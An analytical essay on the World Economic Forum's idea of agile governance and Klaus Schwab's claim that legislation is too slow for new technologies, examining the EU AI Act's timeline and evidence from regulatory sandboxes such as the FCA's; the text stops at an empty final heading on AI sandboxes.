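# Agile governance: the World Economic Forum and Klaus Schwab on regulating AI and other new technologies

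## What the World Economic Forum means by agile governance

Agile governance is the World Economic Forum's name for a way of making policy on fast-moving technologies, in which governments write rules in small steps, try them out, revise them often, and share the work with companies and civil society groups. The Forum developed the idea between 2015 and 2018 and took the word "agile" from software development. Its regular examples include AI, drones and self-driving vehicles.

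Large companies fund the Forum, a foundation near Geneva that hosts the yearly meeting of business and political leaders at Davos. Klaus Schwab, a German engineer and economist, founded it in 1971 and led it for over fifty years, according to DW's *World Economic Forum chairman Klaus Schwab steps down* (2025). In April 2025 he resigned as chair and board member with immediate effect, the World Economic Forum (2025) announced. He left during an investigation into alleged misconduct, according to Geo News' *Christine Lagarde elected as next World Economic Forum chair* (2026). That August the World Economic Forum (2025) reported minor irregularities but no evidence of material wrongdoing by Schwab. On 4 December 2026 the trustees chose Christine Lagarde, the outgoing president of the European Central Bank, as the next chair. She should start in the second half of March 2027, and until then Larry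 Fink of BlackRock and André Hoffmann of Roche remain co-chairs, according to Xinhua's *Christine Lagarde elected chair of World Economic Forum* (2026).

Schwab also coined the term "Fourth Industrial Revolution". By his count, the first three revolutions used steam to mechanise production, electricity to make mass production possible, and electronics and computing to automate it. The fourth is the present merging of digital, physical and biological technologies, including AI. This merging is awkward for regulators because each agency has a remit, such as aviation, medicines or banking, and a product that combines several technologies may fall under several agencies or none.

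### From a software manifesto to a policy programme

In 2001 seventeen software developers published the Agile Manifesto, a short statement against specifying a whole program in advance and then building it to that plan. It consists mainly of four preferences, each in the form "this over that". The developers added that they also valued the second item in each pair, but less than the first.

In 2015 one of the Forum's expert groups, the Global Agenda Council on the Future of Software and Society, rewrote those preferences for governments in a paper titled "A Call for Agile Governance Principles". Victoria Espinel chaired the council. She heads BSA, the trade association of the software industry. The vice-chair was Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at MIT. Three members of the Forum's staff, Mergenthale, Landale and Guthrie, in *From Reactive Policy to Agile Governance*, quote the council's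 four values, which pair up with the originals roughly like this:

| Agile Manifesto (2001) | Forum council (2015) |
|---|---|
| Working software over comprehensive documentation | Outcomes over rules |
| Responding to change over following a plan | Responding to change over following a plan |
| Customer collaboration over contract negotiation | Participation over control |
| Individuals and interactions over processes and tools | Self-organization over centralization |

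The council kept one line of the Agile Manifesto word for word. It changed the meaning most in "outcomes over rules". The developers wanted to spend less effort on documentation, which describes a program but isn't needed to run it. The council wanted governments to rely less on rules, which are part of the law itself, since courts apply them and people plan around them.

The council reasoned, as Mergenthale and colleagues quote it, that timely solutions matter more than compliance with a static checklist, and that governments should develop policy through small changes that they test and measure as they go. It also thought technology had made self-organization more practical, because knowledge and power can now spread more widely.

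In practice, "outcomes over rules" tends to produce rules that bind firms to a result but let them decide how to achieve it. The Forum's favourite example is Rwanda, whose government began writing performance-based drone regulations in 2017, which the Forum helped draft. According to the World Economic Forum's *Global Technology Governance* (2019), these regulations allow a firm to test a new aircraft if it can prove that the aircraft meets minimum safety requirements. Lawyers call this approach outcome-focused regulation, and it did not originate in software development.

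Schwab gave the idea a much larger audience. He presented agile governance as the remedy for legislation he thought too slow, first in a December 2015 essay for *Foreign Affairs* and again in his 2016 book *The Fourth Industrial Revolution*. The Forum's white paper followed in 2018, though sources give different dates. *How governance is changing in the 4IR*, by Elmi and Davis, lists it as January 2018, when the Forum launched an initiative of the same name at Davos, while the paper's publication page gives 24 April.

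The council's thinking carried over to the new programme. Espinel, the council's chair, and Broekaert wrote one of the articles that introduced it, *How can policy keep pace with the Fourth Industrial Revolution?* The article reduces the four values to three principles. Policy should aim at goals instead of box-ticking. It should draw on data and pilot programmes, and change if it misses its goals. And it should be transparent and open to a wider group of participants. Self-organization is no longer a principle, although the article recommends industry self-regulation as a way to speed things up.

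### The definition, part by part

The World Economic Forum's white paper *Agile Governance* (2018) defines agile governance as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking". It adds that governments no longer develop policy alone and that the work increasingly involves many kinds of stakeholder. An overview that the Forum adapted from the paper a year later defines most of the terms.

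"Adaptive" is the central term. It means that governments keep watching how a policy performs and "upgrade" it, whereas they used to pass a law and revisit it after a scandal. "Human-centred" comes from design thinking, in which designers build rough prototypes early and correct them to meet users' needs. Here the users are the people whom the policy governs. "Inclusive" means that more of the affected parties take part in the process. The overview uses "sustainable" more for policy that lasts than for environmental protection. Such policy lasts because someone maintains it and because business and civil society do part of the work.

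Mergenthale and colleagues quote a further sentence of the definition, which describes a continual readiness to meet change and learn from it while contributing to "actual or perceived end-user value". That phrase is software language, and it is hard to say who the end user of a drone regulation is. It could be the operator, the customer waiting for a parcel, or the people under the flight path who never asked for the deliveries.

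The second clause of the definition makes agile governance a kind of multistakeholder governance, in which companies and civil society groups take part in rule-making alongside governments. (Diplomats contrast this with multilateral rule-making, in which only states take part.) The role of companies and civil society groups can vary widely. A ministry may consult companies and then decide alone. Or a legislature may pass a statute that makes a private body's technical standard mandatory, in which case the private body has in effect written the law. Singapore's 2019 standards for self-driving vehicles fall between these two cases. A committee of the national standards council led the work, together with the vehicle industry, researchers, insurers and government agencies.

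The clause is hard to dispute as a description, because the World Economic Forum defines governance as making decisions and exercising authority to guide behaviour, which many private bodies do. Its own list of global rule-makers includes Facebook's data policy, which at the time covered almost 2.4 billion monthly users, alongside the World Trade Organization. But under the definition of agile governance, good policymaking "acknowledges" the private role, which could easily lead to the view that governments ought to hand over more of the work. That view needs its own argument, since companies may already write rules without having any right to. Mergenthale and colleagues recognise this difficulty. They write that technology companies have no political mandate, so governments must find ways of working with them that protect human rights and that the wider society accepts as legitimate. The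 definition does not specify who decides when the parties disagree.

### Two routes, and a condition

The Forum describes two ways to make governance more agile. One is to work around existing institutions, using experiments and special units that leave the legal system as it is. Elmi and Davis's examples are MindLab, a policy laboratory that the Danish government set up in 2002; the European Union's Policy Lab; and Sweden's regulatory sandbox (a supervised trial under relaxed rules) for self-driving cars in Gothenburg. The other is to reform the institutions themselves by changing who makes decisions and how, and by creating new sources of authority. The Forum concedes that few groups, if any, have managed this.

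The Forum's writers differ on how much institutional change they want. Elmi and Davis like workarounds partly because they are cheaper than structural change. Broekaert and Espinel want new sources of authority and public-private bodies that extend governance beyond existing institutions. A reader who meets the phrase "agile governance" in a policy document should check which approach is being proposed, because a new rule-making body with corporate members raises far more constitutional questions than a policy lab inside a ministry.

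For both routes, the Forum sets the condition that agile governance "in its ideal form" does not give up rigour, effectiveness or representativeness for speed, or rank speed above the duty to protect people. The intent is clear enough, but it is less clear how this could always hold, because representing people is part of what makes policy slow. In *Here's how agile governance could help manage global uncertainty*, Lord Callanan, then a British business minister, complains of long processes in which officials collect all the evidence and secure buy-in from stakeholders before they act. Evidence and buy-in are more or less what the Forum means by rigour and representativeness. Elmi and Davis are fairer to slow governments, noting that they are complicated partly because they must represent and serve entire populations, which no company has to do.

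The Forum's best available answer is that some consultation can happen after a rule takes effect. If the first version is small and provisional, people can respond to an actual rule and officials can correct it. Whether this works depends on how easy it is to correct a rule once it is in force, so the argument relies partly on rules being like software in that respect.

### How far the software analogy holds

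An agile team releases a small working version of a program, watches how people use it, and changes it within days or weeks. The team can tolerate mistakes because it can restore the previous version and users who dislike the product can stop using it.

Lawmakers have something like a software rollback. They can repeal a law, or write into it a mandatory review or a sunset clause, which makes the law lapse on a set date unless they renew it. Regulators can withdraw guidance or an exemption even faster. But repeal mostly affects the future. It restores the old text without undoing what happened under the new one, such as the building of a plant to meet a standard, or an injury to someone whom a relaxed standard failed to protect. Software rollbacks can't undo everything either, since restoring an earlier version of a program won't retrieve personal data that a faulty release has leaked. The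 difference between repeal and a software rollback is one of degree, and it grows with time and the number of people involved.

A World Economic Forum paper gives the example of ride-sharing. By the time many city governments pushed back against the platforms for breaking existing rules, large numbers of residents relied on them for transport or income and had become a powerful interest group on the companies' side. The same paper cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easy to control while nobody yet knows what is wrong with it, but slow and expensive to control once people do. Supporters of agile governance can reasonably take this as a reason to start early with provisional rules. But it also weakens their case, because a provisional permission stops being provisional in practice once millions of people depend on it.

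Exit carries over from software to government less well than rollback does. People can delete an app they dislike, though less easily if an employer requires it or all their friends use it, but to escape a traffic law they would have to move to another country. The people who bear the risk of an experiment are also often not part of it, like a pedestrian on a road where a company is testing driverless cars. Software teams learn a lot when users leave, because falling use is a sign that something is wrong. A regulator gets no such signal from people who cannot leave, and has to rely on complaints, courts, elections and consultation. "Participation over control" therefore matters more in government than its counterpart does in software, and it works badly if only the well-organised take part.

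Mergenthale and colleagues end by calling for continuous adjustment. Yet people and firms alike want law to stay the same long enough to plan around it, and the Forum's own staff argue that clear rules give entrepreneurs the confidence to invest. Overnight updates are convenient in software, but a safety standard that changed at that pace would be close to useless to a manufacturer with a three-year design cycle.

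The analogy with software holds best in the lower layers of rule-making, such as technical requirements, guidance and exemptions for small trials. Japan's framework for self-driving vehicles, which Callanan describes, is an example. The government sets goals for the vehicles, grants exemptions for trials, keeps the technical requirements voluntary and revises the regulation based on the results. The analogy is weaker for a general prohibition, or a permission that a whole population will soon rely on, because the two conditions that limit the damage from software mistakes are mostly missing.

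### Who took the idea up

The Forum published a toolkit for regulators in 2020. Late that year Canada, Denmark, Italy, Japan, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed the Agile Nations Charter, an agreement to cooperate on regulating new technologies. The Forum and the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, take part as observers. Within a year the network had ten projects, according to Callanan, on subjects from medical devices to green technology. Neither the United States nor China, where the leading AI developers are based, was a founder. In October 2021 the OECD adopted a recommendation on agile regulatory governance, which does not legally bind its members.

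The Forum's current effort is the Global Regulatory Innovation Platform, a joint project with the cabinet secretariat of the United Arab Emirates. The partners announced the agreement at Davos in January 2025, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Government, (WEF) sign partnership to launch, develop 'Global Regulatory Innovation Platform'* (2025), and launched the platform that July. In *How a new platform is future-proofing governance for the intelligent age* (2025), Kelly Ommundsen, a member of the Forum's executive committee, presents the platform as building on the earlier work on agile governance. The "intelligent age" has largely replaced the Fourth Industrial Revolution as the Forum's slogan, but the complaint about regulation is the same. Ommundsen objects to top-down control and infrequent updates, and wants regulators to revise rules continually and create them together with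 others.

In *New Global Platform Launched to Reimagine Regulation in Age of Disruptive Tech* (2025), the World Economic Forum promises three things within two years, by July 2027: a playbook of policy frameworks and case studies, an index of how ready governments are to regulate new technologies, and a hub where regulators and innovators test solutions together. The platform has so far produced a white paper, the Forum's *The Regulatory Frontier*, with cases such as Brazil's payment system Pix. In November 2026 its news page, *News & Highlights*, listed the launch and several articles, but no release of the playbook, the index or the hub. Børge Brende, the Forum's president at the launch, has stepped down; Alois Zwinggi took over as interim president in February 2026, according to the Forum's *Press Statement from Co-Chairs André Hoffmann and Larry Fink* (2026).

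Boston Consulting Group is the platform's "knowledge partner", and the other experts come from the Forum's industry communities and its network of chief legal and compliance officers. The World Economic Forum's launch release does not mention any civil society organisations.

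## Schwab's argument that legislation is too slow

Schwab's case for agile governance takes up only a few paragraphs of the *Foreign Affairs* essay, which the Forum reprinted in January 2016. Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument of Schwab's essay *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016) goes like this:

1. Technology now changes at a speed without historical precedent, and the pace is exponential where earlier revolutions were linear.
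2. Governments developed their present ways of making policy during the Second Industrial Revolution, when officials had time to study an issue and then impose a framework from the top down.
3. Legislators and regulators are therefore, for the most part, unable to cope.
4. So regulators must adapt continuously and learn to understand what they regulate, and for this they need to collaborate closely with business and civil society.

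The essay gives no example of a regulator failing to cope. Schwab's book of the same name, *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2016), has more detail. It contrasts the spindle, which took almost 120 years to spread outside Europe, with the internet, which spread across the globe in less than a decade. The comparison is loose, since Schwab notes in the same passage that 4 billion people, more than half the world's population, still had no internet access.

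Still, the claim about speed has some support. According to Brookings' *A blueprint for technology governance in the post-pandemic world*, people have adopted new technologies much faster with each industrial revolution, and a firm may now need only weeks to introduce a product while changing the law takes years. That last comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because it counts the whole process of changing a law but only the launch of a product, and the research behind a product can also take years.

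### Faster rules or sturdier ones

Schwab qualifies this argument in the book but not in the essay. He writes that the need is "not necessarily more or faster policy-making" but a system that produces more resilient frameworks. He denies that agile governance means ceaseless activity and asks for more "space for stillness" to think about important decisions. He also blames the 24-hour news cycle for pushing leaders to react at once.

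The emphasis had moved by 2018, when the World Economic Forum's *Fourth Industrial Revolution Book Calls for Urgent Upgrade* (2018), the press release for Schwab's next book, called on leaders to update rules constantly and be as nimble as the technologies and the private firms that create them. In February 2025, two months before he resigned, Schwab told an audience in Dubai that governments "need to adapt at lightning speed", according to the World Governments Summit's *Klaus Schwab outlines role of governments in adapting to 'Intelligent Age' transformation* (2025). He said people had generations to adjust to earlier revolutions but have only years to adjust to this one.

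Resilience and nimbleness are different remedies. A resilient rule, such as a duty not to sell unsafe goods, does not need rewriting when the technology changes, whereas a nimble regulator rewrites its rules often. The two can coexist if legislatures set long-term goals and regulators keep revising the details, which is probably the most charitable reading of Schwab. On that reading, though, much legislative slowness is harmless, and his complaint applies mainly to whoever writes the details.

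### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The World Economic Forum's toolkit *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020) describes three problems in regulating new technologies. The "pacing problem" is that regulators have trouble keeping up with new products and business models. The "coordination problem" is that an innovation's effects fall partly outside any one regulator's sector or territory. The "responsibility problem" is the difficulty of deciding who should manage a risk when many parties contribute to it. After a driverless car crashes, for example, the fault could lie with the maker, the software supplier or the owner. Only the pacing problem is about speed, so legislators who acted faster would still have to decide which agency is in charge and who pays for the crash.

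The toolkit also warns that regulators who act too late may fail to address emerging risks, while those who act too soon may stifle the technology or write ineffective rules because they don't yet understand it. This is a version of the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge argued in 1980 that by the time people know what is wrong with a technology, it is hard to change.

The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem need different remedies, though people often confuse them. Faster lawmaking would reduce the pacing problem but do little about the dilemma, because a legislature that acts early knows no more than anyone else does at that stage. Better information and rules that are easy to reverse would help with the dilemma, and this is where agile governance has the most to offer.

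Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, defends an approach similar to agile governance, in which regulators look ahead, experiment and learn. She recalls that before 2017 regulators around the world thought cryptocurrency too immature to need rules in financial markets. Then a wave of coin offerings caught them unprepared. In 2023 the European Union became the first major jurisdiction to regulate crypto-assets, after the trading platform FTX had collapsed.

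### What the Forum's figures measure

The consultancy Deloitte found that 67% of the current sections of the US Code of Federal Regulations had never been edited since their creation. This is one of two figures in the toolkit that look like measurements of the pacing problem. The Forum uses it to argue for clauses that force a review at a set time. It is reasonable evidence for that, since a rule that nobody has edited in decades may also be one that nobody has checked. But it can't show that legislation is slow, because the code holds rules written by agencies, not statutes passed by Congress. An unedited rule also isn't necessarily obsolete. It may be a definition, a safety limit that is still right, or a rule that is only a year old. And an edit may only correct an address. To measure lag, someone would have to sample the rules and check how many no longer serve their purpose.

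The other figure comes from a British survey in which 92% of businesses expected their revenue to suffer over the following two to three years if regulators did not keep pace with disruptive change. The businesses were answering a hypothetical question, so their answers don't show whether regulators are falling behind. Different firms could also mean opposite things by "keeping pace". A start-up may want an old licensing rule removed, while its established rival wants regulators to apply the rule to the start-up.

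The Forum declines to call its toolkit a good-practice guide because, in many cases, too little is known about what the initiatives achieve. The toolkit also says that existing regulations often leave much more room for innovation than businesses realise. If so, some of the problems firms blame on slow law arise because they don't know what the law already allows, and a good advice line would fix those more cheaply than a new way of governing.

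### How often the law has to catch up

In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, Bennett Moses (2003) objects that people complain of law failing to "keep up" without defining what that means. She argues that most new technology doesn't require the law to change. Killing someone with a newly designed device is still murder, and the existing rules of the road apply to the latest car.

Courts must decide cases even when the law is unclear. In 1955 an English court had to determine when and where a contract takes effect if one side accepts it by telex, a machine for sending typed messages over a wire. Earlier cases had set one rule for acceptance by telephone and another for acceptance by post. A telex message was written, like a letter, but it arrived instantly, like a call. The court chose the telephone rule, so Parliament didn't need to pass a new law.

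Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, sorts the legal problems that technology does cause into four kinds: new conduct may need a special law, it may be uncertain how an old law applies, an old law may cover too much or too little, or an old law may no longer serve its purpose. The last happened to American statutes that denied farmers compensation for damage by stray cattle unless they had fenced their land. The statutes kept the range open while fencing was expensive, but stopped doing so once barbed wire made it cheap. Courts can settle many of the uncertainties and agencies can amend their own outdated rules, so only some of these problems have to wait for a legislature.

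The worry is also much older than the Fourth Industrial Revolution. Bennett Moses notes that by 1858 lawyers had published two treatises on the legal problems of railways. The technology policy blog Technology Liberation Front (2018) quotes the bioethicist Wendell Wallach as saying that "there has always been a pacing problem", although Wallach, like Schwab, worries that the pace has picked up.

Defenders of agile governance can fairly reply that general law mostly works after the damage is done. Bennett Moses grants that courts adapt the law slowly and piecemeal. A court convicted the founder of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud and money laundering. Fraud was a crime long before cryptocurrency existed, so the law already covered what he did, but the conviction came after FTX had collapsed. Ahern takes the case as proof that regulators could no longer leave the sector unsupervised. General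 law is a better answer to Schwab when the harm is small and a court can compensate for it than when the harm reaches millions of people before the first hearing.

Statutes can also provide for their own updating. Bennett Moses proposes that the legislature set a fairly general goal and let an expert agency write the working rules, because an agency with technical staff can usually amend them faster than a legislature can. She uses car brakes to show why it is hard to write a lasting rule into the statute itself. A law that requires anti-lock brakes will exclude a better brake invented later. A law that requires cars to stop within a set distance allows any brake that achieves this, but it would still exclude a car that stops poorly and avoids collisions by radar. A law that told everyone to preserve human life would never go out of date, but no manufacturer could act on it. The Forum's outcome-focused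 regulation faces the same difficulty, since an outcome vague enough to last may be too vague to enforce.

Many regulators already work this way, which answers much of Schwab's complaint without giving companies any new role. However, the Deloitte figure raises the possibility that agencies leave old rules alone even when they can change them. American agencies have also lost some freedom since Bennett Moses wrote. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so agencies now depend more on clear authority from Congress.

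### Why lawmakers wait

Some delay is sensible. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* notes that regulators would waste much effort if they rushed to write rules for an innovation that then failed to catch on. The Dispatch, an American magazine, compares regulation to an investor's option, since regulators can act now or later, and waiting has value while new information is still arriving. But the Academy also lists less defensible causes of delay, including faults in the regulatory process and in the regulators.

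Other delays are political, and some of the best evidence for this comes from Schwab and the Forum. In his 2016 book, Schwab observes that Europe has well-defined rules on personal data while many other places have weak ones or none. These governments all faced much the same technology at the same time, so its speed can't explain the difference. In the 2018 release, he warns that the world took more than a decade to develop a collective response to climate change and must not take as long again. But coal and oil are old technologies, and that delay came from governments disagreeing about who should bear the cost of giving them up. The toolkit reports that governments fast-tracked rule changes for telemedicine and drone delivery during the COVID-19 pandemic, which suggests that they can move quickly once enough people want the same thing.

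Thierer (2022), who favours flexible, decentralised governance, argues in *Governing Emerging Technology* that legislation falls behind because of the fragmentation of American society and the nature of legislation, as well as the speed of innovation. This seems right, since a divided legislature would be slow to regulate AI even if the technology stopped changing. Agile governance wouldn't obviously fix this, because bringing more parties into the process adds interests to reconcile.

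### Whether agile governance follows

People who think legislatures are too slow disagree about what to do. Some want to regulate sooner and more strictly. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), which opposes this approach, cites one writer who wants governments to regulate AI "early and often". *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) starts from the pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma and proposes binding checks before release, in which a single breach of a safety condition blocks a model's release. An essay in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same problem, recommending rules that expire and suggesting that doing nothing may sometimes be best.

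There is also a case for keeping law slow. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that rushing to govern new technology may sacrifice the law's durability and its generality, the principle that law applies to everyone, whether or not they are in political favour. A rule that officials renegotiate every year with the firms it covers is more open to favouritism than a fixed rule.

Schwab's step from continuous adaptation to close collaboration with business assumes that companies know things regulators can't learn in other ways. This is often partly true, but a government can also hire engineers, demand documents or run its own tests. Singapore's Civil Service College, in *Governance Amid Technological Disruption*, accepts that policy moves too slowly and wants the state to become an expert user of technology itself. It cites three government data scientists who helped investigate mysterious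 disruptions on a metro line in 2016. Schwab wants regulators who truly understand what they regulate, and better staffing is a more direct way to get them than collaboration with business.

Schwab also treats the pace of technology as fixed in this argument, so that only the law can adjust. He isn't consistent about this, since he also writes that technology is not an outside force beyond human control. *CRISPR Democracy*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that science and technology "govern lives as surely as law does". If so, how fast companies release products is a proper subject for political decision, and slowing a release addresses the pacing problem as much as speeding up a rule does.

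Ahern's defence is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on haste. She argues that waiting is not neutral, because gaps in regulation leave new firms unsure whether their product is legal, old frameworks may favour established companies, and businesses can move to whichever country has the lightest rules. She wants regulators to look ahead and run small experiments so that they are ready when they need to act. Governance should be "timely but not hasty", in her view, and she thinks rapid policy changes in young and complex fields are rare and should stay rare. Her position is close to Schwab's in 2016 and far from "lightning speed".

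### The EU AI Act as a test case

The European Union's AI Act is the obvious test of Schwab's argument, because the most important AI product of the period appeared while legislators were still working on the text.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| December 2023 | Parliament and Council agree on a text with a chapter on general-purpose models |
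| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models begin |
| June 2026 | Parliament adopts the "Digital Omnibus", which amends the Act |
| August 2026 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models begin |
| December 2027 | New date for most high-risk duties, originally August 2026 |
| August 2028 | New date for the remaining high-risk duties |

The Commission's proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use. The Council and Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, which include the language models behind chatbots, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Much of this supports Schwab's argument. The proposal was nineteen months old when ChatGPT came out, and its categories did not fit well with a model that people could use for almost anything. The EU's AI Office could not enforce duties against the makers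 of such models until three years and eight months later. By then the companies had replaced their 2022 models several times.

But the ordinary legislative process did adapt, since legislators rewrote the draft before they passed it. Slowness helped in this case, because a parliament that had finished by the autumn of 2022 would have had to reopen the law almost at once. The Act also has agile parts: the Commission can amend the list of high-risk uses without a new statute, a code of practice fills in the duties for general-purpose models, and member states must set up regulatory sandboxes. The first major revision came within two years of entry into force. It delayed some duties and added restrictions on AI-generated intimate images of people who had not consented, as ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation* describes.

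The postponement fits Schwab's account worst. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that it delayed the main high-risk deadline by sixteen months and left the content of the duties unchanged. These duties cover uses such as hiring, which had been in the proposal since 2021. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the powers over general-purpose models, the newest part of the law, kept their date of 2 August 2026. If the speed of technology had caused the delay, the newest part should have been postponed first.

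Politics explains more of the delay. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the language around the omnibus was about simplification, lighter burdens and competitiveness, and argues that Brussels only bought itself time. The Commission also had a practical reason to propose the delay, because the technical standards that firms would use to show compliance were not ready. Private standards bodies, with industry experts on their committees, write those standards, so part of the delay arose where business already shares in the rule-making.

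## Regulatory sandboxes and what they have shown

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited trial in which a firm tests a new product on real customers under a regulator's supervision, usually with some rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), introduced the first one in November 2015. Around 50 countries had followed by 2020, according to *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020). Sandboxes are the closest agile governance comes to running experiments, so they are a good place to look for evidence that it works.

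A regulatory sandbox lets customers use a product that could lose them money or hurt them. It limits the damage mainly by capping how many people can use the product and for how long. In programming, by contrast, a sandbox is an isolated environment where software can run without affecting the rest of the computer.

Regulators also run advice services, where officials tell a firm how the existing rules apply to its idea without relaxing them or testing the idea. Some countries call these services sandboxes too, so the World Economic Forum's 2020 toolkit uses the term "testing initiatives" instead. Advice is cheaper and reaches more firms, but a regulator learns more from a trial.

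An experimentation clause is a provision in a law that lets officials exempt someone from the law's requirements for the length of a trial. A sandbox is one way to use such a clause. Italy passed a very broad clause in 2020, called the "right to innovate". It allows a company or university blocked by a rule to ask the government for a temporary exemption. If the trial succeeds, the ministry considers changing the rule for everyone. Germany has narrower clauses for energy, media and transport.

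### How a sandbox runs

The toolkit divides the work into six steps:

1. Planning: the regulator finds out what is holding firms back. Some only need advice, which makes a trial unnecessary.
2. Access: it invites applications and publishes the eligibility criteria and the relief on offer.
3. Triage: it chooses firms by how new the product is, how much regulation stands in its way and how much the public might gain. Many regulators also check a firm's compliance record.
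4. Dialogue: the regulator and the firm agree on a testing protocol, including safeguards for customers and a way to settle disputes.
5. Testing: the firm runs the trial, shares its data and reports problems as they come up.
6. Learning: the regulator evaluates the trial and, if necessary, changes the rules for all firms.

The last step is easy when the obstacle is the regulator's own guidance. When the obstacle is a statute, a sandbox can only postpone the problem of slow legislation that Schwab describes. The exemption may run out before the legislature acts, and a firm with a successful product would then have to stop selling it. The toolkit therefore suggests reforming the law while the trial is still running.

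Regulators give firms relief in several ways. In a "no enforcement action" letter, a regulator promises not to act against a firm for specified conduct during the trial, although the rule stays in force. A temporary licence lets a firm do something that normally requires full authorisation. The FCA gives firms a restricted authorisation to serve a limited number of customers, and a case officer to help them through the rules. Under the EU's AI Act, a firm that follows the authority's guidance in a sandbox is exempt from administrative fines but remains liable for damage to third parties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches*. This seems sensible, because the state waives only its own penalties and not other people's right to compensation.

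San Francisco's trial of rental e-scooters is the toolkit's clearest example. The city's Board of Supervisors passed legislation that allowed the transport agency to run a pilot. The agency received 12 applications, judged them on safety, equity and accountability, and issued permits to two companies. The permits allowed up to 625 scooters for the first six months and up to 2,500 after that if the companies met certain criteria. When the pilot ended, the agency issued permits to four companies and used what it had learned to set conditions on parking, complaints and community engagement.

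The stepped cap was a good idea because the city could see how 625 scooters affected its pavements before allowing 2,500. Scooters are also easy to remove if the trial goes badly. But the toolkit reports only one result, that people were taking 6,700 rides a day after the pilot. This is evidence that people wanted scooters. The city had regulated them because of safety and nuisance, and the toolkit gives no figures for either.

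### What sandboxes did for firms

According to the toolkit, evidence about regulatory experiments is scarce because they are new and, in some cases, because regulators didn't evaluate their own trials properly.

The most careful evidence concerns the FCA's sandbox, which admitted 118 firms in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019. Cornelli and colleagues studied whether admission helped these firms raise money. They compared firms that had already entered with firms admitted later, rather than with other financial start-ups, because the FCA selects firms with genuine innovations and well-developed test plans, which investors might have backed anyway. Both groups had passed the same selection, and their entry dates were unrelated to their observable characteristics. Entry led to 14% to 15% more capital over the following two years. A second comparison, with firms of similar age,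 industry and location that never entered, showed an increase of 15.1%, or about $700,000. The chance of raising any capital rose by 50%.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies that completed successful testing in the FCA's sandbox received 6.6 times more investment than their peers. But the FCA had already selected promising companies for the sandbox, and this figure covers only those that tested successfully, so selection probably explains much of the gap. The 15% figure is a better estimate of the sandbox's effect.

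The effect on funding was strongest in the first two quarters after entry, and after four quarters it was small and statistically insignificant. Since the tests lasted six months, much of the extra money came before anyone knew the results. Cornelli and colleagues conclude that investors treated admission as a certificate of quality. Young and small firms gained most, which fits this explanation, because investors know least about them. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, which suggests that part of the benefit came from the case officer's guidance. An advice service could offer much of that guidance without relaxing any rules.

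*Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), the later journal version, adds that sandbox firms were more likely to survive and took out more patents. Firms outside the sandbox may also benefit. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) found that after a start-up joined the sandbox, more start-ups entered its industry and other start-ups there raised more money. So the sandbox may not simply have moved investment between rival firms, although the increases could be partly because the FCA chose firms from industries that were already growing.

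### What sandboxes did for the public

Cornelli and colleagues say that too little time had passed to evaluate the effects on financial stability or consumer surplus, which is the value customers get from a product beyond what they pay. Protecting both is part of a financial regulator's job. Fundraising is a poor measure of either, because investors may be just as willing to back a firm that profits from confusing its customers. A study of the public effects would compare complaints, losses and compensation among customers of sandbox firms and customers of similar firms outside the sandbox.

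Fundraising is also weak evidence of regulatory learning, which is the main reason for having sandboxes in agile governance. Learning should show up as a changed rule, like San Francisco's parking conditions. OECD's *Tools for agility* (2025), a review of experimental policymaking, puts early regulatory learning first among the benefits of sandboxes. But its examples, such as a Danish energy park exempt from electricity regulations and a German waterway for testing autonomous boats, mostly describe the projects and include little about which rules changed as a result.

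The same review recommends randomised trials to measure the effects of policies. A regulator with more qualified applicants than places could draw lots among them, which would give researchers a fair comparison group and make it harder to accuse the regulator of picking favourites.

### Objections to special treatment

The toolkit acknowledges that a sandbox can give the chosen firms an unfair advantage. It recommends that regulators advertise the scheme openly, apply objective criteria, limit the support in time and aim it at genuine market failures, such as rules so complex that they keep small firms out. The time limit is a weak safeguard if investors reward admission itself, because a firm keeps the money it raised even after the relief ends. Places are also scarce, since the FCA's groups averaged around 25 firms. The OECD adds that start-ups may struggle to grow once a trial is over,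 whereas larger companies have the resources to carry on. The best remedy is to change the rules quickly for everyone, so a regulator that doesn't learn from its sandbox is also being unfair to the firms it left out.

Another objection is that citizens have no say when a regulator and a firm negotiate safeguards in private. The World Economic Forum proposes involving citizens at key points in the design, running and evaluation of a sandbox, and publishing the safeguards and lessons. But in its own six steps, regulators typically publish high-level details, without commercially sensitive information, after they have agreed on the trial, when it is late for a resident to ask for a different safeguard. San Francisco did better, because elected supervisors authorised the pilot and the agency published detailed information on how it made its decisions.

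A regulator that selects a firm and helps it through the paperwork may also become its sponsor, with some stake in its success. The toolkit recommends keeping enforcement separate from the experiment to avoid regulatory capture. This should help when an official is tempted to go easy on a firm, but it does less about the goals of the agency as a whole. Attracting investment to financial start-ups was one of the main objectives of the FCA's sandbox, and an agency that counts money raised as success has less reason to look for harm.

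### AI sandboxes in late 2026

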